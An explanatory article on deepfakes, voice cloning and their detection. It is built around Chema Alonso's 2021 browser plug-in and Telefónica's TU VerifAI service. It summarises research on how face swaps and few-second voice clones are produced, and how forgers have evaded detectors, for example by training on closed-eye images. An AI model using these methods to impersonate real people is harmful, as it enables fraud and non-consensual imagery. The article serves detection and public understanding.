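# Chema Alonso on deepfakes, voice cloning and detecting synthetic media

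## Who Chema Alonso is and how faces and voices are faked

Chema Alonso (José María Alonso Cebrián, born in Madrid in 1975) is a Spanish computer-security researcher and technology executive. He explains security on Spanish television and has demonstrated faked faces and voices in public. At Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, his teams built a 2021 browser plug-in for detecting faked video and TU VerifAI, a service that checks images, video and audio for fakes.

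Synthetic media means images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A face swap is a deepfake video that puts one person's face on another person's body. A voice clone is a model that generates new speech in a particular person's voice, and making one requires a recording of that person.

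Alonso came to synthetic media from security research. According to Cloudflare TV's *From SQL Injection to Cloudflare VP*, his career began with a 1998 paper on SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands through a website's input forms. The next year he started working at Informática 64, a security firm he founded, according to MWC Barcelona's conference biography *Chema Alonso*. He earned a doctorate in computer security at Rey Juan Carlos University and started a blog, "Un informático en el lado del mal" ("A computer scientist on the side of evil"), which the speakers' agency Thinking Heads ranks among the most-read security publications in Spanish.

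Telefónica bought Informática 64 in 2013 and made it the core of ElevenPaths, a new cybersecurity unit with Alonso as chief executive. He joined the group's executive committee in 2016 as Chief Data Officer and later became Chief Digital Officer. According to Telefónica's *Chema Alonso*, he led innovation, data, platforms and digital products in that post. He left in 2025, when a new executive chairman, Marc Murtra, replaced much of the top management, as TelcoTitans' *New Telefónica boss wields axe* (2025) reported. That August he joined Cloudflare, a US company that carries and protects internet traffic, as vice president and head of international development.

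### Swapping a face

The classic face swap needs pictures of two people: the target, who appears in the video, and the donor, whose face will replace the target's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe the steps in *Celeb-DF*, their paper on a collection of fake celebrity videos they built for testing detectors. Software finds the face in every frame and marks its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these landmarks to rotate and scale each face into a standard position, then crops it.

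During training, one neural network, the encoder, compresses a cropped face into a list of numbers, the code. Another network, a decoder, redraws the face from the code. The two people share one encoder E, but each person i has a separate decoder Dᵢ. For each picture x of person i, training adjusts E and Dᵢ to reduce the pixel-by-pixel error |x − Dᵢ(E(x))|, alternating between the two people. It doesn't require pictures in which both people have the same expression.

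Because both decoders share one encoder, the encoder's code represents what the two faces can have in common, such as expression, while each decoder supplies the features that make its own person recognisable. To swap the faces, the operator encodes a frame of the target (person 2) and passes the code to the decoder of the donor (person 1), which is written D₁(E(x₂)). The output is the donor's face with the target's expression. The software then warps it to the size and angle of the original face, trims it with a mask and smooths the boundary so that it blends into the frame.

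Almost every step can leave an artefact, a trace of the process that made the file. Early swaps drew faces only 64 or 128 pixels across, which looked soft once enlarged. The skin colour might not match the neck, the edge of the mask might show, and the face might flicker because the facial landmarks jittered from frame to frame. To fix these faults, Li and colleagues drew faces at 256 pixels, varied the colours during training and corrected them afterwards, widened the mask and smoothed the landmarks across frames. Most of the detectors they then tried struggled with the result. Many of these detectors had shown high and sometimes near-perfect accuracy on older collections, probably partly because those fakes were poorly made.

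*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), notes that a model of this classic kind works for only one pair of people. Every new pair therefore requires new training. Newer generators avoid this by representing identity in a general way. *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2024) describes a common design, the generative adversarial network or GAN. A face-recognition network reduces a photograph of the donor to numbers that represent identity. A second encoder extracts features from the target picture, and a generator combines the two. Training penalises the generator when its images differ from the target picture, when their identity numbers differ from the donor's, and when another network can tell them from real photographs. Once trained, the generator needs only one photograph of a donor, even one who was not in the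 training data.

GAN swappers run fast, but many process each frame separately, so the face can flicker. The most realistic recent systems are diffusion models and closely related models, which start from random noise and remove it over several steps, guided by the donor's picture and the target video. Some of them blank out the target's face and fill the hole, which loses fine detail in expression and lighting. Others keep the whole target video as a reference, but then the old face interferes with the new one.

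In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this competition is. Across test videos whose donors resembled the original person to varying degrees, identity similarity changed by more than 0.75, while the reconstruction error normally used for training changed by less than 0.05. A model could leave the old face in place while barely increasing that error, so they added a separate identity term to the training. They also restricted the computation to the area around the face and had the model produce video in short chunks, each continuing from the end of the last. Their system, StreamingSwap, runs at 20 frames a second on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes.

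Face swapping in single images has also become faster. In *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping*, Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) reduced the many denoising steps to one and matched the best multi-step model with 28 times fewer network evaluations. They also found that the usual identity test favours face swappers trained with the same face-recognition network that does the scoring.

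### Cloning a voice

For a long time, most people's voices were protected because few recordings of them existed. Gómez García (2026), a professor of signal theory at the University of Granada, recalls in *Cuando un desconocido tiene la voz de quien más quieres* that speech synthesis in the 1990s meant recording a speaker for hours, cutting the audio into fragments and joining them together. The neural systems of the mid-2010s sounded far better but still needed hours of one person's speech with a transcript. Such recordings existed only for public figures and willing volunteers. Current systems learn to speak in general from thousands of voices, then need only a few seconds of a new voice to imitate it.

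Voice cloning starts with the speaker's vocal characteristics. Qwen3-TTS, an openly released model trained on more than five million hours of speech, can take these from a recording in two ways (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*). It can reduce the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. It can also continue from the recording and its transcript in the same voice, which its developers say preserves rhythm and intonation better.

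The speech model then generates new speech piece by piece, with the text and the speaker's characteristics as conditions. Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, write this in its general form. If y stands for the text and the voice sample, and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are successive slices of sound, then

p(X | y) = p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | x₁, y) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, y) · …

Each slice depends on the words, the voice and everything generated so far. In their system the slices belong to a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The model produces a coarse version first, then fills in the detail. A final network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. The faster version of Qwen3-TTS skips the spectrogram and instead predicts compact audio codes, one set for every 80 milliseconds, which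 a small decoder converts directly into sound.

Unlike the methods above, which start from text, voice conversion starts from speech. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rendering one person's utterance in another's voice without changing the words. A caller using a text-based clone has to type every reply or have a language model write it, but with live conversion the caller can just talk.

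Delay used to spoil live voice conversion, but it is now short. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a converter that collects 160 milliseconds of speech and takes another 52 to process them, about 212 in all, on a single core of a server processor with no graphics card. *Zero-VC* (2026) cuts the collection time to 20 milliseconds, not counting computing time. Text-based cloning is about as quick once the text exists. The Qwen Team measured 97 milliseconds to the first audio from its smaller model.

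### Recording, time and skill in 2026

Francisco José Ramírez Vicente of Telefónica writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* that cloning a person's face and voice now takes less than five minutes, and that one person at a computer can do what once required advanced knowledge or substantial resources. His article, about a training day for Spanish Civil Guard officers in Valencia, doesn't name a tool or give any measure of how good the five-minute fake is. The figure is still believable given the research literature, at least for a short clip made by someone who has already installed the software.

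The Qwen Team need three seconds of speech to clone a voice, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives three to ten seconds as the normal range for modern systems. Gómez García points out that a WhatsApp message or a TikTok video contains that much, and so does a fake telephone survey. One photograph can be enough to fake a face, and *VFace* (2026) extends image face-swapping tools to video without retraining.

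The bigger change is in the time required. *OGAN* (2020) reported that training one classic face-swap model took several days on high-end graphics processors. Someone using a generator that works from one photograph doesn't have to train a model. StreamingSwap processes 20 frames a second, so a one-minute video at the usual 30 frames a second would take about a minute and a half.

Cloning a voice still takes some skill. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-TTS and three other open voice cloners. When they corrupted one word in the transcript that accompanies the voice sample, the share of Qwen3-TTS outputs that their timing check flagged for repeated, skipped or invented words rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. With three-word transcripts, it reached 65%. Very short samples are therefore unreliable if the operator mishears them, but the embedding route avoids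 this problem because it needs no transcript.

The choice of tool matters more. Baroudi and colleagues played three listeners a real meeting recording next to its clone and asked which was real. Guessing would have picked the clone half the time. Listeners chose Qwen3-TTS clones as the real one in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on the cloning method, and the other systems' clones in at most 9%. A steady speaking rate and the absence of breathing and background noise gave the clones away. Detecting a clone is harder on the telephone, where people have no genuine recording to compare it with. Gómez García cites a 2025 study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which listeners who knew they were listening for fake voices recognised only about six in ten.

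### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector is a program that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic, and somebody has to choose the score above which a file counts as fake. AASIST, the free audio detector that Baroudi and colleagues ran on the same clones, examines about four seconds of sound and returns one score for "fake" and one for "genuine". It labels the clip fake when the fake score is higher. This puts the threshold at zero for d, the fake score minus the genuine score, or at 50% if a tool converts d to a percentage with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

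Users can change this threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms (genuine files marked as synthetic) but lets more fakes through, and lowering it does the opposite. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The table gives both rates for the meeting recordings, alongside the listeners' errors.

| Voice cloner | Clones flagged as fake | Genuine recordings flagged as fake | Rounds in which listeners took the clone for real |
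|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, from audio and transcript | 13% | 17% | 27% |
| Qwen3-TTS, from speaker embedding | 1% | 17% | 36% |
| Chatterbox | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| XTTS-v2 | 89% | 17% | 6% |
| F5-TTS | 36% | 14% | 1% |

Only the clones from XTTS-v2 stand out clearly. Each detector figure comes from a hundred pairs of clips, so the gap between 13% and 17% is too small to matter, but the gap between 1% and 17% means that the detector rated the embedding clones as more genuine than real people. The detector's errors also don't match the listeners' errors. F5-TTS fooled the listeners least, but the detector still missed nearly two thirds of its clones.

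Even with the good result, most alarms would be false in practice, because most calls are genuine. If 10 calls in 1,000 used an XTTS-v2 clone, then at the rates in the table the detector would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 168 of the 990 genuine calls, so about 19 in 20 alarms would be false. A bank could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss some of the 9 clones.

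That trade-off is possible only when genuine and fake files tend to get different scores. On air-traffic-control radio, AASIST flagged 99% of the genuine recordings and between 75% and 95% of the clones, and no threshold would separate the two reliably. Baroudi and colleagues blame the noisy, narrow-band radio channel, which is very different from the studio-quality speech in the detector's 2019 training data. AASIST's trouble with Qwen3-TTS on clean speech looks more like poor generalisation, meaning that the detector works badly on fakes made by methods absent from its training data. Baroudi and colleagues used the free download of AASIST unmodified, so their figures don't show the best a detector can do. None of their four sets of recordings came from ordinary telephone calls, where most voice fraud happens.

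## The 2021 browser plug-in for detecting fake video

At OpenEXPO Virtual Experience 2021, an online technology conference, Alonso presented a Chrome plug-in for detecting deepfakes. *OpenEXPO Virtual Experience*, an account of the talk on the technology site HWLibre, credits the plug-in to Alonso "together with his team". According to *OpenEXPO*, on the technology site Linux Adictos, any user could select a video and run the tests on it. The plug-in drew on four methods that researchers outside Telefónica had published between November 2018 and December 2019.

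According to HWLibre, Alonso called for both forensic analysis of images and extraction of biological data. The first looks for artefacts in the picture, and the second for signs of a living body, such as a pulse.

### The figures in the talk

Both articles report about 15,000 fake videos in 2019 and almost 50,000 in 2020, and put the pornographic share at 96%, without naming a source. The 96% also appears in Telos, a magazine published by Fundación Telefónica, in a passage that draws on a report by Deeptrace, a company that counted deepfakes online. Telos also reports that the number of fake videos had doubled in nine months and that the four main deepfake pornography sites had attracted 134 million users since February 2018. The 15,000 probably comes from Deeptrace as well, but the origin of the 50,000 is unclear. If it came from a later count, Linux Adictos was wrong to apply the 96% to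 it without evidence that the share had stayed the same.

If it had, about 2,000 of the 50,000 videos were not pornographic, and only some of those can have been disinformation. Yet both articles present deepfakes mainly as a tool for hoaxes and disinformation campaigns. Linux Adictos reports Alonso's view that they could also contribute to a rise in cyberattacks.

The number of videos is a poor measure of political harm, since one convincing clip of a candidate could do more damage than thousands that few people watch. The mix also depends on which videos researchers study. Researchers at UC3M, a public university in Madrid, studied viral AI disinformation in Spain and found that most of the deepfakes showed politicians and artists, often in connection with the news of the day. That sample contained only disinformation, so it doesn't contradict the 96%. But if the 96% is even roughly right,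 a detector could do little for most of the people in these videos, because a pornographic deepfake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### Blinking and pulse

The faces in early face-swap videos rarely blinked. Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, trace this to the training pictures, which usually came from the internet and seldom showed anyone with closed eyes. Li and Lyu, computer scientists at the University at Albany in New York, had already helped build a detector that looked for missing blinks. They acknowledged that a forger could defeat it by adding pictures of people with closed eyes to the training data. By August 2021, makers of newer deepfakes were doing this, according to Lutz and Bassett (2021) in *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses*.

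A pulse is harder to fake deliberately. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin of the face, which then absorbs slightly more light. The change in colour is too faint to see, but a camera can record it. Software averages the colour of a patch of skin in each frame and checks whether that average rises and falls at a plausible heart rate. A face swapper that draws each frame separately has no obvious way to maintain this rhythm. Lutz and Bassett cite a 2020 detector, FakeCatcher, that separates real from fake videos by these changes in blood volume. However, heavy video compression can erase such small colour changes, and a generator that follows the target video closely might carry the original person's pulse into the fake.

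None of the plug-in's four methods measures blinking or pulse. The closest to doing so is the head-pose method, which Lutz and Bassett group with blink and pulse detectors because it also depends on the picture showing a person. As the two articles describe it, the plug-in was almost entirely an image forensics tool.

### Looking for the join

Two of the four methods look for flaws left when software pastes a new face into an existing frame. Li and Lyu's method looks for the blur in early face swaps, where the enlarged face had less fine detail than the hair, neck and background around it.

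Li and Lyu trained their detector without using any deepfakes. Training a face swapper to generate them would have taken about 72 hours on a graphics card. Instead, they collected 24,442 pictures of real faces and, during training, altered half of each batch to imitate deepfakes by shrinking or enlarging the face, blurring it and warping it back into place. They trained four standard image-recognition networks to tell the altered pictures from the untouched ones, and ResNet-50 did best on single frames.

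They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a user should expect. On UADFV, a collection of 49 real and 49 fake videos, ResNet-50 reached 97.4% for single frames. On a second collection, DeepfakeTIMIT, it reached 99.9% when the swapped faces were generated at 64 pixels across and 93.2% at 128. The weakest network, VGG16, fell from 84.6% to 57.4% between the same two sizes.

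Sharper fakes were therefore already harder to catch in 2018. A generator that draws the face at the resolution of the surrounding frame removes the signal altogether, and a year later the 256-pixel faces of Celeb-DF were a step in that direction. Li and Lyu attributed the small faces to limited computing power and production time, both of which were bound to improve. They didn't explain what this meant for their detector, but they promised to keep improving it as deepfakes evolved and to test it on videos that had been compressed repeatedly.

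The head-pose method compares two estimates of head pose, one calculated from the middle of the face and one from the whole face. A face swap replaces the middle of the face but leaves the outline of the jaw and cheeks unchanged. Yang, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses*, found that the generator moved the landmarks in the middle by an average of 1.5 pixels in a face 64 pixels across. They reasoned that the two estimates should differ when the face is fake.

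To calculate a pose, their software finds landmarks in the picture and fits an average three-dimensional face to them. For landmark i, let (xᵢ, yᵢ) be its position in the picture and Pᵢ its position on the average face. The software looks for the rotation R, shift t and scale s that minimise

Σ ‖ s · (xᵢ, yᵢ, 1) − K(R · Pᵢ + t) ‖²

where K describes the camera's focal length and the centre of the image. It does this once with the central landmarks and once with the central and outer ones together. If θ is the angle between the two resulting head directions, then 1 − cos θ measures how much they disagree. For genuine images Yang and colleagues found values mostly up to 0.02, or about 11 degrees. Most fakes fell between 0.02 and 0.08, or 11 to 23 degrees.

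The final detector fed the full differences in rotation and position to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of points. Yang and colleagues trained it on frames from 70 of the UADFV videos and tested it on the other 28. The AUC was 89% for single frames and 97.4% for whole videos. It was 84.3% on a separate set of images from a US defence research programme. Yang and colleagues attributed the lower score to blurry faces that made the landmarks hard to place.

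These results didn't hold up. Lutz and Bassett, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, repeated the work and got a similarly high score on UADFV. Then they ran the original detector on 111 genuine photographs, including 56 of the actor Nicolas Cage, and it reliably marked those of Cage as fake. Every fake in UADFV has Cage's face, so the detector had learned to recognise him. Li and Lyu's blur detector also did well on UADFV, but it can't have learned this shortcut, because its imitation fakes used the same faces as its genuine pictures.

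Lutz and Bassett also found an error in the pose calculation. Facial landmarks lie almost in a plane, so the true pose fits them about as well as a quite different one in which the camera views the face through the back of the head. In 96% of the UADFV training frames, at least one of the two calculated poses was backwards. In a third of the frames, exactly one was backwards, and this happened four times as often in fake frames as in real ones. The detector could use this difference, even though the difference had nothing to do with face swapping in general. Correcting the error lowered the AUC on UADFV from 98% to 88%.

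On four newer collections, including Celeb-DF, the original detector scored between 46% and 54%, no better than guessing. Retraining it on each collection gave 45% to 60%. Lutz and Bassett suggest that the mismatch might not show up at all because good landmark software places points hidden by sunglasses or stray hair where they would fit the visible ones. When Lutz and Bassett gave it a photograph in which someone had shrunk the middle of George Bush's face, it moved the outer landmarks inwards to match.

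A generator could remove the geometric signal by reproducing the target's landmarks exactly or by redrawing the whole head. Yang and colleagues didn't discuss either possibility, and the only difficulty they mentioned was blur. Lutz and Bassett's evidence suggests that forgers didn't need to change anything to avoid detection.

According to both press articles about the plug-in, it found inconsistent poses with HopeNet, a neural network that estimates the angle of a head directly from an image. Yang and colleagues instead found landmarks with the software library DLib and took the average face from another library, OpenFace2. Alonso's team may have replaced that part of the method, or the articles may be wrong. If the team did replace it, they avoided the backwards poses, but they would still have needed two estimates from different parts of the face, and the published results wouldn't apply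 to their version.

### Learning from examples of fakes

The other two methods train a neural network on large numbers of real and fake images to find the differences, rather than starting from a particular fault.

For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) took 1,000 YouTube videos of people facing the camera and altered each one in three ways. One program swapped faces with the classic encoder and decoders, another did so with older computer graphics, and a third, Face2Face, kept the person's identity but changed the expression. This produced more than 1.5 million fake images. To detect them, the researchers tracked the face, cropped an area slightly larger than it and passed the crop to XceptionNet, an image-recognition network they retrained for the task.

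They compared XceptionNet with a method based on hand-designed statistics and with 143 people, mostly computer science students, who saw each image for two to six seconds. The table gives the percentage of images each classified correctly.

| Detector | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, face only | 99.4 | 97.5 | 85.5 |
| XceptionNet, whole image | 83.5 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
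| Hand-designed statistics | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.4 |
| People | 72 | 71 | 61 |

Compression matters for a browser plug-in because almost every video on the web has been compressed, often more than once. Rössler and colleagues built a harder test with 700 images from new videos, which they had resized and compressed in ways unknown to anyone submitting a detector. They also picked a difficult frame from each video. XceptionNet's accuracy fell to 78.3%, and it marked about one genuine image in five as fake. The forgeries still came from the same three programs, so the test didn't measure how well the detector would spot forgeries made with a new one.

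No single improvement in generators defeats a detector of this kind, but it can fail on video from a new generator, which may leave different traces. Rössler and colleagues wrote that, with new methods of manipulation appearing "by the day", researchers needed detectors that could work with few or no training examples.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image by sliding small filters across it. CNN generators build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a coarse grid and filtering the result, which can leave regular patterns too faint to notice. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether generators had enough of these patterns in common for a detector trained on one to catch images from the others.

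They trained ResNet-50 on 720,000 images, half real and half generated by ProGAN, then tested it on 11 generators. They measured average precision, which, like AUC, is higher when a detector ranks fakes above real images. Guessing again gives 50%. The version they considered a good compromise averaged 92.6%. It also scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, a generator released after they first wrote the paper.

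The detector's results on face swaps, which mattered most for the plug-in, depended heavily on how it was trained. Wang and colleagues tested it on the classic swaps from FaceForensics++. It scored 98.2% when trained on clean images, 89.0% when a tenth of the training images were blurred and compressed, and 66.3% when half were. But detectors trained only on clean images got worse on every collection once the test images were blurred or compressed. Whoever built the plug-in had to choose between a version that detected face swaps well and one that could better withstand the compression of web video. The two articles don't record which they chose.

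According to HWLibre, the method confirms that CNN-generated images share systematic flaws, but Wang and colleagues called this only an "intriguing possibility". They expected their detector to work on future generators only if those used "similar underlying building blocks". All 11 generators they tested enlarged and filtered images in much the same way, but diffusion models work differently and don't necessarily leave the same patterns.

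The "for now" in the title reflects another worry, that synthetic images could become completely indistinguishable from real ones. Wang and colleagues wrote that this would happen if a GAN's generator ever fully defeated the network trained to tell its images from real ones, which had not happened in practice. They also noted that a forger could evade the detector more easily by generating many images and publishing one that passes. Their detector did no better than chance on faces altered with Photoshop.

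Contrary evidence existed before Alonso's talk. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020), Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring tested leading detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed images, and concluded that such detectors were not yet robust enough for real-world use. Two of the three researchers worked for the Dutch National Police as well as the University of Amsterdam.

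### What remains unknown about the plug-in

The published results don't show how accurate the plug-in is, and neither article gives a figure. It is also unclear what the team trained. HWLibre mentions training on "your own database to improve efficiency", which could mean that Alonso's team gathered its own examples. Linux Adictos mentions only a model trained on "its own database", which could just as well be the FaceForensics++ collection.

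Neither article explains how the plug-in combined four results into a verdict, or whether it left that to the user. The choice would have made a large difference. Suppose each method catches 90% of fakes, raises false alarms on 10% of genuine videos and errs independently of the others. If one alarm is enough to mark a video as fake, the plug-in catches nearly every fake but also flags 34% of genuine videos. If all four methods must flag the video, false alarms almost disappear, but the plug-in misses 34% of fakes. Real detectors often fail on the same videos, so the actual figures would differ. Including a head-pose method that performs at chance would make either rule worse.

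The articles name no one on the team besides Alonso, so it is unclear who wrote the software or how much of it was his work. It is also unclear whether the public could ever install it. Linux Adictos refers to "any user", but both articles link only to the conference website for more information, and neither Alonso nor Telefónica appears to have published a technical description, a download or test results.

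## TU VerifAI, Telefónica's service for detecting generated images, video and audio

### From research to a paid service

Telefónica's *AI-Generated content detection*, a web page that probably dates from 2023, judging by its use of the name Bard for Google's chatbot, describes several teams at the company working on detecting generated text, images, video and voices. Their concerns included cheating in schools, telephone fraud, fake news, election manipulation, and AI beauty filters, which they thought might harm young people's health. They wrote that the biggest challenge was keeping detection methods up to date with the new generators that appeared every week.

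TU VerifAI, the service that followed, checks images, video and audio but not text. Telefónica doesn't explain why it left text out. Its article *What is an AI detector and how does it work?* warns that text detectors can be wrong and give only a degree of certainty, but the same is true of detectors for images, video and audio.

Telefónica presented "TU VerifAI PRO Beta" at its Innovation Day, which EuropaWire (2024) dates to 17 October 2024. TU is the brand for technology products sold by Telefónica Innovación Digital, the subsidiary that Alonso ran as chief executive. According to TelcoTitans' *Telefónica hits R&D accelerator with TU expansion*, Alonso presented the new TU services himself. His only quoted remark in Telefónica's announcement is about Tu.com, the platform that sells them, which he called an incubator that let the company try out products and sell them directly around the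 world. Neither source includes any comment from him on how well TU VerifAI works, or shows that he helped design it.

Telefónica's website still listed TU VerifAI in July 2026, the year after Alonso left the company, although the listing doesn't show how many customers the service has or how often Telefónica updates it. On 30 November 2026, the company also published *Clonación de voz con inteligencia artificial*, a public guide to voice cloning and suspicious calls.

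### Several engines, separate results

TU VerifAI runs each file through several detectors, some made by Telefónica and some by other companies. It then shows the customer the detectors' results, according to Telefónica's *TU VerifAI, detection of AI-generated or manipulated content*. Companies can also connect their own software to the service through an API. A bank could use this to check the selfie or video a new customer submits as proof of identity before it opens the account.

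Telefónica doesn't name the engines or tell customers what to do when the engines disagree. This matters more for ordinary users than for specialists. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) points out that fraud experts and journalists have the skills to interpret a detector's output, while ordinary users tend to rely on it more directly.

The only indication of *TU VerifAI*'s price comes from a user study. Telefónica invited volunteers to a 45-minute interview in Madrid in February 2025 and offered them ten free analyses "valued at 45€", or €4.50 each. Companies using the API may well pay a different rate. Telefónica promises an "accurate and reliable diagnosis" but has published no detection rate or false-alarm rate for *TU VerifAI*.

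An example with invented figures shows why a service might want more than one engine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are fake, and an engine detects 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine files. It flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine files, so only about 15% of the flagged files are fake. At €4.50 a file, the checks would cost €45,000, or €500 for each fake detected.

Now suppose that a file counts as fake only if a second, equally good engine agrees. If the two engines err independently, the result is:

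- correct flags: 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81
- false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 25

About 77% of flags are now right. The service misses nine more fakes but avoids about 470 false alarms.

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 assumes that the two engines' false alarms are independent. Real engines are more likely to wrongly flag the same files, because their developers often train them on the same public collections and look for similar artefacts, and every engine receives the same blurred or compressed file. If the second engine repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 would remain alongside the same 81 correct flags, so only about a quarter of all flags would be right.

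### What Telefónica and Hiya presented at MWC 2025

Three Telefónica employees and a business development director from Hiya, a call-security company, promoted TU VerifAI at MWC 2025, the mobile industry's trade fair in Barcelona. Alonso was not among the speakers. *Security in the age of AI* (de los Santos, Jurado et al., 2025), the slides for the talk, described several kinds of scam and presented TU VerifAI as the solution, but included no test results.

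Most of the figures on the slides came from other companies. According to Sumsub, an identity-verification company, detected deepfakes quadrupled between 2023 and 2024 and made up 7% of all fraud attempts. Detections also rise when companies check more files, so deepfake fraud may have grown more slowly. Another slide listed 95,000 deepfake videos in 2023, up 550% since 2019. This implies about 14,600 in 2019, close to the 15,000 in Alonso's 2021 talk. The slides also cited a Deloitte forecast that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027.

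Hiya's own product identifies scams in real time during calls, whether the voice belongs to a person or a machine, according to the mobile operators' association GSMA (*Hiya*, 2025). The slides don't indicate whether Hiya supplies one of TU VerifAI's engines.

### Detecting a cloned voice on the telephone

Audio detectors look for differences between human and generated voices. Some use measurements engineers have chosen, such as pitch, loudness and the energy in different frequency bands. Others, including AASIST, use a neural network that learns the differences from examples. Either kind can fail on a call, because the telephone network changes the sound before it reaches the detector.

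Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) measured the effect in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*. They took 36 measurements from each of 25,380 clean recordings and trained a classifier to separate genuine speech from the output of six generators. They then tested it on 181,566 recordings, with fakes from 13 other generators. The test recordings covered seven channels. One had no compression, and the others included landline and mobile codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission.

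They reported that the equal error rate rose from 9.5% on clean speech to 23.5% on the test. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine files it wrongly flags. The unfamiliar generators probably caused some of that rise, but the rate also varied by 13.1 percentage points between channels, and the classifier was unstable on telephone channels.

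The sampling rate is part of the explanation. A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half that rate, so traditional telephone channels, which take 8,000 samples a second, lose everything above 4,000 hertz. Earlier research that Sukhdeve and colleagues cite found the clearest traces of synthesis in the high frequencies. The codec also stores the remaining sound less precisely, which can blur the fine detail that many detectors depend on.

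Only four of the 36 measurements differed greatly between genuine and fake speech, and all four involved the first formant, the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth. It averaged 666 hertz in genuine recordings and 553 in fakes, well within the range that a telephone carries. A classifier using only these four measurements varied by just 3.4 points between channels, but it was hardly more accurate, with an equal error rate of 17.0% on clean speech and 22.9% on the test. It would also struggle with some voice conversion, because one system that filters a real person's speech produced an average of 660 hertz, almost the same as genuine speech.

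The compression used in internet calls and voice messages can also cause detection errors. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors made more errors as codecs used fewer bits per second. Some of the codecs they tested were neural codecs, which rebuild speech with a neural network, much as a voice generator does. With two of these, the extra errors at low bit rates were mainly genuine speech flagged as fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that neural codecs harm detection more than MP3 and other conventional compression. The most fragile detectors were those that had learned to treat codec artefacts as a sign of a fake.

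Telefónica has patented a voice detector that would run on the user's phone. *Protecting voice communications privacy and security from synthetic voice threats*, by Gómez Guerrero, describes how it analyses an incoming call and warns the user if the voice seems artificial. The article doesn't mention TU VerifAI, and it probably appeared after Alonso had left Telefónica, since the company created Gómez Guerrero's author page in December 2025.

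The patented system examines the magnitude and phase of the sound. Magnitude is how strong each frequency is at a given moment, and phase is the point its wave has reached in its cycle. The kind of spectrogram described earlier records only magnitude, so a generator that works from one has to supply the phase itself and may get it slightly wrong. Gómez Guerrero writes that these characteristics are hard to fake even with the most advanced generators, but gives no test results. Running the detector on the phone protects privacy because the audio never goes to an outside server. Compression still affects the audio, since the call has already passed through the network's codec.

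The system can also disguise the user's voice before it leaves the phone, so that a caller can't record and clone it. Users can report fake voices that the detector missed, and their phones then help retrain it without sharing the recordings. These reports could introduce errors, because people often mistake clones for real voices.

### Tests on fakes collected online

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on files that people had come across and suspected of being fake. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection site. The files came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team of seven labelled them as real or fake by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for visible or audible faults. The team left out files it couldn't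 classify.

The researchers tested three standard open detectors for each medium and 22 commercial ones from seven companies, including Hiya. Their contracts prevented them from publishing each company's scores. They also retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best AUC in each group. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Medium | Best open detector, as downloaded | Same detector on its original test data | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
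|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 63% | 96% | 82% | 79% |
| Audio | 58% | 100% | 92% | 93% |
| Images | 56% | 94% | 73% | 90% |

No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. The best one for images was almost always right when it flagged a file, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio scores are probably too high because the labels were partly based on the detectors' own results. When the team couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible faults and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. But people had already found every file suspicious, which makes the collection harder to classify than an ordinary mix of genuine and fake files.

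Retraining improved audio detection the most. AASIST's score rose from 43%, slightly worse than guessing, to 91%. Chandra and colleagues suggest that commercial detectors perform better mainly because they have better training data. If so, a service like TU VerifAI depends heavily on how often the makers of its engines collect new fakes.

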